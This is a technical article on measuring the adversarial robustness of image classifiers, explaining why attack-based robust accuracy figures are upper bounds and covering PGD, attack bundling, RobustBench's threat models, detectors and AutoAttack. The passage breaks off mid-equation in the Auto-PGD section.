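# Measuring adversarial robustness: why benchmark figures are upper bounds and how stronger attacks lower them

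## What robust accuracy is and why an attack only bounds it from above

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers have studied it most closely in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, published adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained classifier return the wrong label. Researchers have since published thousands of papers on attacks and defences, and they need a way to state a given network's robustness as a number that other people can check.

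An attack can reduce a network's accuracy drastically. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a crude attack that changed each image in a single step. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly) and zero robust accuracy. Robust accuracy takes longer to define than clean accuracy and much longer to measure.

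### The definition

A classifier $f$ with $C$ classes turns an image $x$ into $C$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$, called logits, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The image is a list of numbers, 3,072 of them in CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the image.

Evaluators define the allowed perturbations by choosing a norm, which measures the size of $\delta$, and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest size they permit. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual CIFAR-10 budget in $\ell_\infty$ is $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The usual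 $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5, which the attacker can use on one value or spread evenly over the whole picture, changing each value by a little over two brightness steps. The symbol $\Delta$ denotes the set of allowed perturbations.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, define robust accuracy as the fraction of data points for which the model predicts the correct class under all perturbations in $\Delta$. For a test set of $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, that is

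$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \arg\max_{c} f(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta \Big\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

Because the model must be correct for every perturbation in $\Delta$, an image counts as a failure if even one perturbation causes an error. $\Delta$ includes the zero perturbation, so an image that the model already gets wrong also counts as a failure, and $R$ can never exceed clean accuracy. An evaluation can accidentally count such an image as a success, because an attack sometimes changes a wrong answer to the right one. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that an estimate of attack success that could not track these reversals was 3.09 percentage points too low on average, across 684 model-attack pairs.

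$R$ also depends on the budget $\epsilon$. Increasing $\epsilon$ only adds perturbations to $\Delta$, so $R$ can fall or stay the same but never rise. A robust accuracy figure is meaningless without its norm and budget. $R$ takes the worst case over perturbations but averages over images, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) rightly objects that a figure of 90% gives no information about which inputs are easiest to attack.

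### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack is any procedure that proposes perturbations. If an attack finds a $\delta$ in $\Delta$ that makes the model mislabel image $x_i$, anyone can confirm the error by running the network once. The image then does not count toward robust accuracy, and no later finding can change that.

If an attack finds no harmful perturbation, either none exists or the attack missed it. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *New CleverHans Feature* that a different attack might still have fooled the model on the same example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the same asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, where a defender must show that no attack works while an attacker needs only one that does.

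The bound follows by counting. Let $S$ be the set of test images on which the model is truly robust, and let $S_A$ be the images that survive attack $A$, meaning that the model labels them correctly both before and after the attack. A truly robust image has no harmful perturbation for $A$ to find, so it must be among the survivors. Hence $S$ lies inside $S_A$, and

$$R = \frac{|S|}{n} \;\le\; \frac{|S_A|}{n} = R_A .$$

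The two sides are equal only if $A$ breaks every image that can be broken. The bound holds however $A$ works. Random noise gives a valid upper bound, and so does an attack that leaves every image unchanged, for which the bound equals the clean accuracy. Some papers state the result in terms of errors. The "lower bound on the worst-case error rate" in Goodfellow's report is equivalent to an upper bound on robust accuracy.

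The inequality holds only if the attack's successes are valid. Each perturbation must lie within the budget, because a successful change of 9/255 doesn't show that the model fails at 8/255. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a success outside the stated threat model (the assumptions about what the attacker knows and may change) can be useful research, but they do not count it as a break of the defence. The altered image must also have valid pixel values. Adding $\delta$ can push a value below 0 or above 1, so attack code clips the result back into range. An evaluator who neglects either check may count invalid successes and report a figure below the true robust accuracy.

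The correct label must stay the same too. Evaluators choose $\epsilon$ small enough that a perturbed cat is still a picture of a cat, but this assumption fails at large budgets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 or more can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. The model gives that square a single label, which is right for one image in ten when there are ten equally common classes. True robust accuracy at such a budget therefore cannot exceed 10%. Mądry and colleagues found an earlier paper that reported 70% at a budget of 0.7, using a single-step attack. That figure was a valid upper bound, but it was at least 60 points too high if the classes were balanced.

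Lastly, the model has to be deterministic. If a network adds random noise as it runs, its answer to the same image may vary, and repeated attacks will then succeed by luck. If a model classifies an image correctly 95% of the time whatever the perturbation, twenty tries will produce at least one wrong answer with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, about 64%, even though no perturbation works better than another. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids the problem by using a fixed set of noise vectors during each attack. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised models from their leaderboard, partly because such models need a different definition of robust accuracy.

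### Why nobody computes the exact value

Random sampling can easily estimate average behaviour from a few hundred draws, but it is inadequate for measuring robust accuracy, which depends on the worst perturbation, because that perturbation may be extremely rare. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

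An exact method would have to account for all perturbations at once. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once it is fixed which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, and looking for a harmful $\ell_\infty$ perturbation becomes a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. But a network with $m$ ReLUs has up to $2^m$ on-off patterns, which is about $10^{90}$ for $m = 300$.

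Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave a proof that no clever shortcut is likely to remove this difficulty in general. They started from 3-SAT, a classic hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each made of three terms joined by "or". Their construction turns any such list into a network:

- Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and extra ReLUs force it to lie close to one end or the other.
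- Each clause becomes a small block that computes $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - (q_1+q_2+q_3))$, where the $q$'s are the three terms. The block outputs 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is.
- The output node adds up the blocks, and it can reach the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies them all.

A fast way to decide which outputs a network can reach would therefore also solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in the class NP, quickly. Computer scientists call a problem with this property NP-hard, and most doubt that any fast general method exists for one. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) later found flaws in the published proofs, which had not bounded how many digits a solution might need, but found no reason to doubt the result itself.

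Measuring robust accuracy exactly requires determining, for each image, whether the network gives the same class to every point within $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A "no" can always be proved briefly by giving an on-off pattern of the ReLUs under which the network errs, which a linear programme can check, but nobody knows of short proofs for "yes" that work in general. This matches the asymmetry between a successful and a failed attack.

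Approximating the answer is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the smallest harmful perturbation within a factor of roughly $\ln m$ for a network of $m$ neurons. This result measures perturbations in the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that approximating the worst-case output to within some fixed error is NP-hard even for networks only six units wide with smooth activations. The difficulty comes from the non-linearity. If every unit passes its value on unchanged, the *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reduce the question to a single linear programme.

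These theorems concern worst-case networks, and a particular network may be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. But Weng and colleagues report that verifying a network of that size, with just five inputs, could take a few hours for a single data point. A competitive CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs and far more units, and the test set has 10,000 images. Faster proof methods give only a certified lower bound, the share of images they can prove safe. For most large models this bound is far below the robust accuracy estimated using attacks, so benchmarks use attacks instead.

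### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It is a white-box attack, one that uses the model's own gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel value. Misclassification itself gives no usable gradient, because the answer is either right or wrong and a slight change to the image usually leaves it as it was. PGD therefore climbs a smooth stand-in, the surrogate loss $\hat L$, which rises as the model gets closer to an error. From a starting image $x^{(0)}$, usually a random point within the budget, it repeats

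$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big( x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{(k)}} \hat L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big) \Big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction in which each value should move, up or down, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far. This suits the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which moving one value costs nothing extra once another has moved as far. The projection then brings the image back into the allowed region: it resets any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value. (Since the loss goes up, the method is really an ascent, but the name has stuck.)

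Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, list the two usual surrogate losses, written here in terms of the logits $z$ and the correct class $y$:

$$\hat L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = -z_y + \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i}, \qquad \hat L_{\text{margin}} = -z_y + \max_{i \ne y} z_i .$$

The margin loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the model errs. Cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimise in training, depends on the logits of all classes and can be higher for an image the model gets right than for one it gets wrong. Suppose the first of three classes is correct and two perturbed images have logits (1.4, 1.5, 0.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.1). The model gets the first image wrong and the second right, but the cross-entropy is 0.88 for the first and 1.03 for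 the second. An attack that kept only the point of highest cross-entropy would therefore discard the successful perturbation. Gowal and colleagues use a version of PGD that avoids this by checking the model's prediction after every step. They found that the two losses performed about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly better in some cases.

The attack's settings also affect the result. If the step is too small, the search never reaches the edge of the region, and if it is too large, the search keeps jumping over good points. Gowal and colleagues found that a popular choice, a fixed step of about $\epsilon/10$ with the sign function and cross-entropy, was sub-optimal on every dataset and model they tried. They prefer to start with larger steps and shrink them during the search, using Adam, an adaptive optimiser, instead of the sign function.

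Even a well-tuned search can stop at a local maximum, a point from which every small move lowers the loss although a higher peak lies elsewhere. The remedy is a restart, a fresh run from a new random point. If one run breaks a given image with probability 0.1, ten independent runs break it with probability 65% and fifty with probability 99.5%. Mądry and colleagues showed what steps and restarts do to the measured accuracy of one MNIST model, which they had trained on adversarial examples to make it robust:

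| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| Single gradient step | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

All six figures are valid upper bounds on the same model's robust accuracy, which did not change from row to row. Gowal and colleagues later tuned ordinary PGD until it lowered the measured accuracy of the MNIST model on that group's public leaderboard to 88.21%.

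Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. The clustering supports their conjecture, but it concerns the surrogate loss, and near a decision boundary a tiny rise in loss is enough to change the label. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) includes an example in which many restarts lowered accuracy further. Increasing the attack to 100 steps reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but an outside evaluator who used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. That last figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images, so chance could explain a point or two of the drop, but hardly all of it.

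Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to double the number of steps and check whether the attack improves, and they report that at least ten random starts have proved effective. If further increases don't improve the attack, it has found nearly all the adversarial examples it will find. Others may remain, especially when the model has gradient masking, which makes its gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples.

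### Combining attacks image by image

Different attacks miss different images, so evaluators usually run several, and the robust accuracy they measure depends on how they combine the results. Suppose a model correctly classifies the first nine of ten test images. Attack A makes it misclassify images 1 to 3, and attack B makes it misclassify images 3 and 4. Image 5 also has a perturbation that would cause a misclassification, but neither attack finds it.

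| Evaluation | Images still correct | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1–9 | 90% |
| Attack A | 4–9 | 60% |
| Attack B | 1, 2, 5–9 | 70% |
| A and B, image by image | 5–9 | 50% |
| True robust accuracy | 6–9 | 40% |

Robust accuracy depends on whether an adversarial example exists for each image, not on which attack produced it. Images 1 to 4 all have a known adversarial example, so none of them should count as robust. The right count keeps only the images that survive both attacks, $|S_A \cap S_B|/n$, which can never be higher than the lower of the two separate figures. Papers commonly report only the result of the strongest single attack, here 60%, which can give a looser bound. Averaging the two results, to get 65%, would give a looser bound than ignoring attack B.

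Goodfellow calls the image-by-image method attack bundling and gives an extreme example of what can go wrong without it. If there are $n$ images and $n$ attacks, and each attack breaks only one image, a different one each time, then every attack on its own leaves an accuracy of $1 - 1/n$. That is close to perfect when $n$ is large, but together the attacks break every image. Real attacks overlap far more, and Carlini and colleagues, who recommend image-by-image reporting, note that the lowest accuracy under any single attack is often close to the combined result in practice. The same rule applies to restarts, since $n$ restarts of PGD amount to a bundle of $n$ attacks. Bundling also saves computing time, because once one attack has broken an image, the others don't need to be run on it.

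### Three numbers under one name

In the ten-image example, 40% is the true value, 60% is the bound from attack A, and 50% is the lowest bound known so far. For real models, the true value is fixed by the model, the test set and the threat model, but it is usually unknown. The bound from one attack also depends on that attack and its settings. The lowest known bound depends on every attack tried so far, so it can fall years after publication even if the model hasn't changed.

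Papers often call all of these "robust accuracy". Salvatore and colleagues define it over all perturbations, then say that the attack result is an estimate and in fact an upper bound. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) instead defines it as the percentage of samples classified correctly under adversarial attacks, which gives one model a different robust accuracy for each attack. Even nearly identical attacks can give different figures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a shortened form of AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks that RobustBench runs as standard, with 40 steps instead of 100 and one attack left out. Its figures are about half a point above the leaderboard's. They are fine for comparing models within that paper, but half a point is enough to reorder close entries when compared with figures from the full test.

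Upper bounds do not rank models reliably. If one model has a bound of 60% and another 58%, the first may still be less robust, because the attacks may have missed more of its adversarial examples. The best available comparison uses the lowest bound on record for each model. Carlini and colleagues write that if a paper claimed 99% and later work brought the model down to 80%, future papers should cite 80%, and "the original result is wrong." The 99% is still a correct upper bound, but it was wrong as a statement of how robust the model is, which is how most readers would have taken it.

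RobustBench has separate columns for two upper bounds on robust accuracy, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy. When Croce and colleagues described the leaderboard, its top CIFAR-10 entry had 66.58% under AutoAttack and a best known robust accuracy of 66.56%, which the model's developers had found using an additional attack. The difference is two of the 10,000 test images. It reflects only what the extra attack found, and the true value could lie just below 66.56% or well below it.

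## Choosing the threat model and the models a standard test can judge

Before running an attack, an evaluator must decide which perturbations to allow, which images to test, and whether a standard attack is a valid test of the model. RobustBench makes these choices in advance so that its entries can be compared.

### Norm, budget and test images

Croce and colleagues give the attacker full knowledge of the model and set the following limits:

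| Dataset | Norm | Budget | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 5,000 |

CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values by that much, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. For scale, a figure from Salvatore and colleagues implies that two images of random pixels are about 22.6 apart. The ImageNet budget of 4/255 is half as large per value, but a typical input has 150,528 values, so the length can reach 6.1. Croce and colleagues apply this budget to ImageNet models regardless of their input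 resolution because the $\ell_\infty$ norm limits each value separately.

People can usually see such changes at 8/255, although researchers often call them imperceptible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that observers recognised most altered images as altered from 4/255 upwards, and over 80% of them at 8/255. The budgets, which Croce and colleagues took from earlier research, are meant only to keep the label correct, and a person may still recognise a horse in a picture that has visibly been altered.

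The number of test images determines how much a result could vary by chance. For a model near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images, 0.7 with 5,000 and 1.6 with 1,000. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these figures suggest if both are tested on the same images. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, too many for an expensive attack, so Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and published the list. Different versions of the image-processing software still changed one model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, so the researchers also had to standardize the software versions.

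These threat models best fit attackers who can submit an image file directly. Croce and colleagues warn that physical-world attacks differ considerably, and that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. The RobustBench website also gives other reasons for using the $\ell_p$ norms, such as the usefulness of robust models for transfer learning, where a network trained on one task is adapted to another.

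### Three restrictions on the model

RobustBench accepts only models that meet three conditions, each of which excludes a way of making standard attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples.

The model's gradients must generally be non-zero. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the gradient is zero. PGD then stays at its starting point, although a larger move within the budget might change the answer. Attacks that use only the model's outputs can still make progress, but Croce and colleagues note that they perform less well than gradient-based ones.

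The model must also be deterministic. If it adds fresh noise on each run, a gradient computed under one draw of the noise may point the wrong way under the next. Attackers can average the gradient over many draws, but this does not always work.

Lastly, the model must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image. This condition excludes purification defences that try to remove the perturbation by searching for a cleaned-up version of the input, such as the closest picture that an image generator can produce. The model then classifies that version instead. To get a correct gradient, PGD would have to trace the effect of each pixel through every step of the search, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation.

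A model excluded from the leaderboard may still be robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomisation can improve robustness, and that their rules may bias the field against certain lines of research. They accept this risk because no standard attack works reliably on the excluded models, and they promise to relax the rules if one appears. Until then, readers cannot use the leaderboard to compare an adversarially trained network (one trained on adversarial examples) with a randomised or purifying one.

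One randomised defence shows how unreliable the alternative can be. Its developers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes an attack, built for this defence, that lowered the figures to 11% and 14%. An earlier version of the attack had given figures of almost zero, which were also wrong. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the mistake to the perturbation budget. Each round of the attack measured its 8/255 limit from the previous round's altered image instead of the original, so twenty rounds could add up to 160/255. Fort is one of the defence's developers, but the researchers who designed the attack confirmed the error.

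### Are the perturbations too easy to detect?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) object to the standard budget of 8/255. They argue that AutoAttack at this budget alters images so heavily that a simple detector would stop it in practice, and that such a severe benchmark might hold back useful defences.

Their detector comes from *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021). It uses a Fourier transform to break an image into coarse and fine patterns, then passes the strength of each pattern to a simple classifier trained to separate attacked images from clean ones. A second version does the same with the network's internal responses. Lorenz and colleagues tested this second version on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 87% clean accuracy, counting an attack as successful only if it fooled the network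 and escaped the detector. AutoAttack succeeded on 0.33% of images. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for the smallest perturbation that works, succeeded on 47% and 41% respectively.

The network had no adversarial training, so very small perturbations were enough to fool it. AutoAttack does not favour small perturbations, because it counts any success within the budget equally. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the experiment with other budgets, and AutoAttack still fared worse than its rivals. But none of the attacks was designed to avoid the detector. Under a white-box threat model, the attacker knows about the detector as well as the network, and Harder and colleagues left open how their method would perform against such an attacker. Results for earlier detectors are discouraging. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten of them and found that many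 failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. It counts as robust on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within $\epsilon$. Tramèr proves that any such detector can be turned into an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is at least as robust at $\epsilon/2$:

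1. Given a possibly perturbed image $\hat x$, run the detector. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an image $x'$ that it accepts, and use the label of $x'$.

If the attacker has moved the clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search must succeed, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any $x'$ the search finds is within $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ of $x$. A detector that is robust on $x$ correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the new classifier is right.

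For a deep network, this search is intractable, so the construction is not a practical defence. Tramèr uses it to check whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. For one detector, the claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. The argument would fail if unlimited computing time at inference could make a classifier that much more robust, but Tramèr knows of no way to do this.

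The same check applies to the detector that Lorenz and colleagues used. Their network mislabels 13% of clean images, and the detector misses 0.33% of AutoAttack's perturbations. Its reported F1 score implies about 6% false alarms, assuming that half the test images were clean. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves 80% robust accuracy at 8/255. If that held against every attack, it would imply a classifier with 80% robust accuracy at 4/255, where Tramèr put the best adversarially trained network at 79%. An undefended network and a simple statistical detector seem unlikely to match that network, and the DeepFool result suggests that they don't.

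The objection is therefore no reason to treat robust accuracy at 8/255 as too pessimistic. However, it is correct that the score does not predict how often an attack would succeed against a deployed system that also screens its inputs.

### What a single budget conceals

A model's robust accuracy can be measured at every budget instead of one. For each image $x_i$, let $d_f(x_i)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation found that makes model $f$ err, or zero if $f$ is wrong already. The share of images that survive at budget $\epsilon$ is then

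$$\rho_f(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{d_f(x_i) > \epsilon\},$$

which starts at clean accuracy and falls as $\epsilon$ grows. Like any figure from an attack, the measured curve is an upper bound at every point.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured these curves for 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each. Some curves cross, so the model that is more robust at the standard budget is less robust at another budget. When they ranked the models with AutoAttack at a range of budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under $\ell_2$, and all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two places under $\ell_\infty$.

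The CIFAR-10 result probably overstates the instability of RobustBench's own $\ell_2$ ranking. Only four of the 20 models were trained specifically against $\ell_2$ perturbations, and twelve were trained against $\ell_\infty$ ones. RobustBench is meant to test models under the threat model they were trained for, and the ranking of models with similar training may be more stable.

To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). They first construct an imaginary best model, the defence frontier, which on each image needs the largest perturbation that any model in the pool needs: $d^\star(x) = \max_f d_f(x)$. If $\rho^\star$ is its curve and $\epsilon_{\max}$ the budget at which that curve reaches zero, then

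$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \rho_f(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon}{\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \rho^\star(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon}.$$

The area under a model's curve equals its average $d_f(x_i)$, so the DOI is the model's average smallest perturbation divided by the frontier's. Suppose model A fails on two images at 2/255 and 6/255, while model B fails on both at 4/255. At a budget of 3/255, A scores 50% and B scores 100%. At 5/255, A still scores 50% and B scores 0%. The smallest perturbations average 4/255 for each model and 5/255 for the frontier, so both models have a DOI of 0.8.

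The index depends on the pool of models. Adding a third model that fails at 10/255 and 2/255 raises the frontier's average to 8/255 and lowers the scores of A and B to 0.5, although neither model has changed. A DOI therefore means little unless the reader knows the pool, and scores from different pools cannot be compared. The order of the existing models stays the same, because a new model changes only the denominator they share. A stronger attack can change the order, since it may lower one model's distances more than another's.

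Five of the CIFAR-10 models show how the two measures can disagree (all figures in per cent):

| Model | Norm used in training | Accuracy at $\ell_2$ 0.5 | DOI, $\ell_2$ | Accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | DOI, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | $\ell_2$ | 77.1 | 82.0 | 44.0 | 54.5 |
| C19 | $\ell_\infty$ | 70.3 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 83.7 |
| C6 | $\ell_\infty$ | 62.7 | 54.2 | 66.7 | 87.7 |
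| C8 | $\ell_1$ | 62.2 | 73.9 | 35.7 | 43.3 |
| C9 | $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ | 58.9 | 60.4 | 36.0 | 45.6 |

C19 is eight points ahead of C8 at the standard $\ell_2$ budget, but its accuracy falls faster at larger budgets, so its DOI is 14 points lower. The choice of norm matters even more. C6 has the highest $\ell_\infty$ index of all 20 models but ranks in the bottom half under the other three norms, including $\ell_0$, which counts how many values changed. RobustBench has no leaderboard for $\ell_0$ or $\ell_1$.

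The DOI weights all budgets equally up to $\epsilon_{\max}$, the budget at which the hardest image fails on the most robust model, so researchers still have to decide which budgets matter. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area cannot show whether a model is strong at small budgets or large ones, and recommend looking at the curve too. Large budgets also make it less safe to assume that the label stays correct.

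### When the perturbation changes what people see

An evaluation scores every altered image against its original label, even if the image no longer looks like that class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that some altered CIFAR-10 images already stop looking like their original class at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

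They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. With perfect synthetic data, one of them reduces to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms vanish but $E$ remains. Converted to accuracy, this puts the limit near 90%. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

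To find out what caused the limit, Bartoldson and colleagues took their best model, which had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and collected the 2,629 altered test images it got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The human raters' accuracy was about 25% lower on these images than on the clean originals. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one human did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer. Assuming that people would correctly label every image the model got right, average human accuracy on the full altered test set would be 90.46%.

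The match with the predicted 90% is suggestive, but both estimates are rough. The prediction extrapolates far beyond any training run, and the other estimate rests on three raters who knew the study's purpose. Fort has reported a similar effect on a smaller scale. At a lecture, he showed two images altered within 8/255 and had the audience choose from a short list of classes. Most mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had.

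Salvatore and colleagues, by contrast, write that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans. Much of the difference may depend on which network was attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that adversarial images deceive people more easily if they were made by attacking a robust network. The problem should therefore matter most for the robust models near the top of a leaderboard.

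This ceiling applies to models that see as people do, but not strictly to every possible model. A classifier that still answered "horse" after the picture had come to look like a deer would get full credit. All classifiers face a limit only if the budget lets an attacker turn two images with different labels into the same picture, as with the grey square at a budget of 0.5. At 8/255, the two images would have to be within 16/255 of each other in every value, and the rating study did not look for such pairs. Tramèr found a clearer case among the detectors, where one had a claimed score of 74% on MNIST at an $\ell_2$ budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

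Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 correct out of 9,273). The higher score may overstate the model's robustness, because AutoAttack stops at the first perturbation that succeeds, and a different one might have fooled the model while leaving the object recognisable. The 727 images also come from attacks on a single network, and attacks on another would alter the same photographs differently.

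## Running AutoAttack and reading its warning

After settling the threat model and checking that the network meets RobustBench's three conditions, an evaluator usually runs AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that even researchers who tried to follow the field's guidelines could overestimate robustness, and they blamed the lack of a test that worked without re-tuning for each new defence. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, dataset and norm. It is still RobustBench's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

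The ensemble runs four attacks in a fixed order:

| Order | Attack | Uses gradients | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | Yes | One run of 100 steps |
| 2 | Auto-PGD on the DLR loss, targeted | Yes | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| 3 | FAB, targeted | Yes | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| 4 | Square Attack | No | 5,000 queries |

AutoAttack combines the results image by image, so each attack runs only on the images the earlier ones failed to break. A targeted attack tries to push an image into one chosen wrong class. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. They cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

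### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size that the user has to choose. Croce and Hein found that its loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps don't give better final results. Auto-PGD starts with very large steps to explore the whole allowed region, then shrinks them when progress stalls.

Each iteration has two parts. The attack first takes an ordinary PGD step of size $\eta$ to a provisional point $u$, then blends that move with the previous one:

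$$u^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{(k)}} \hat L\big)\Big),$$

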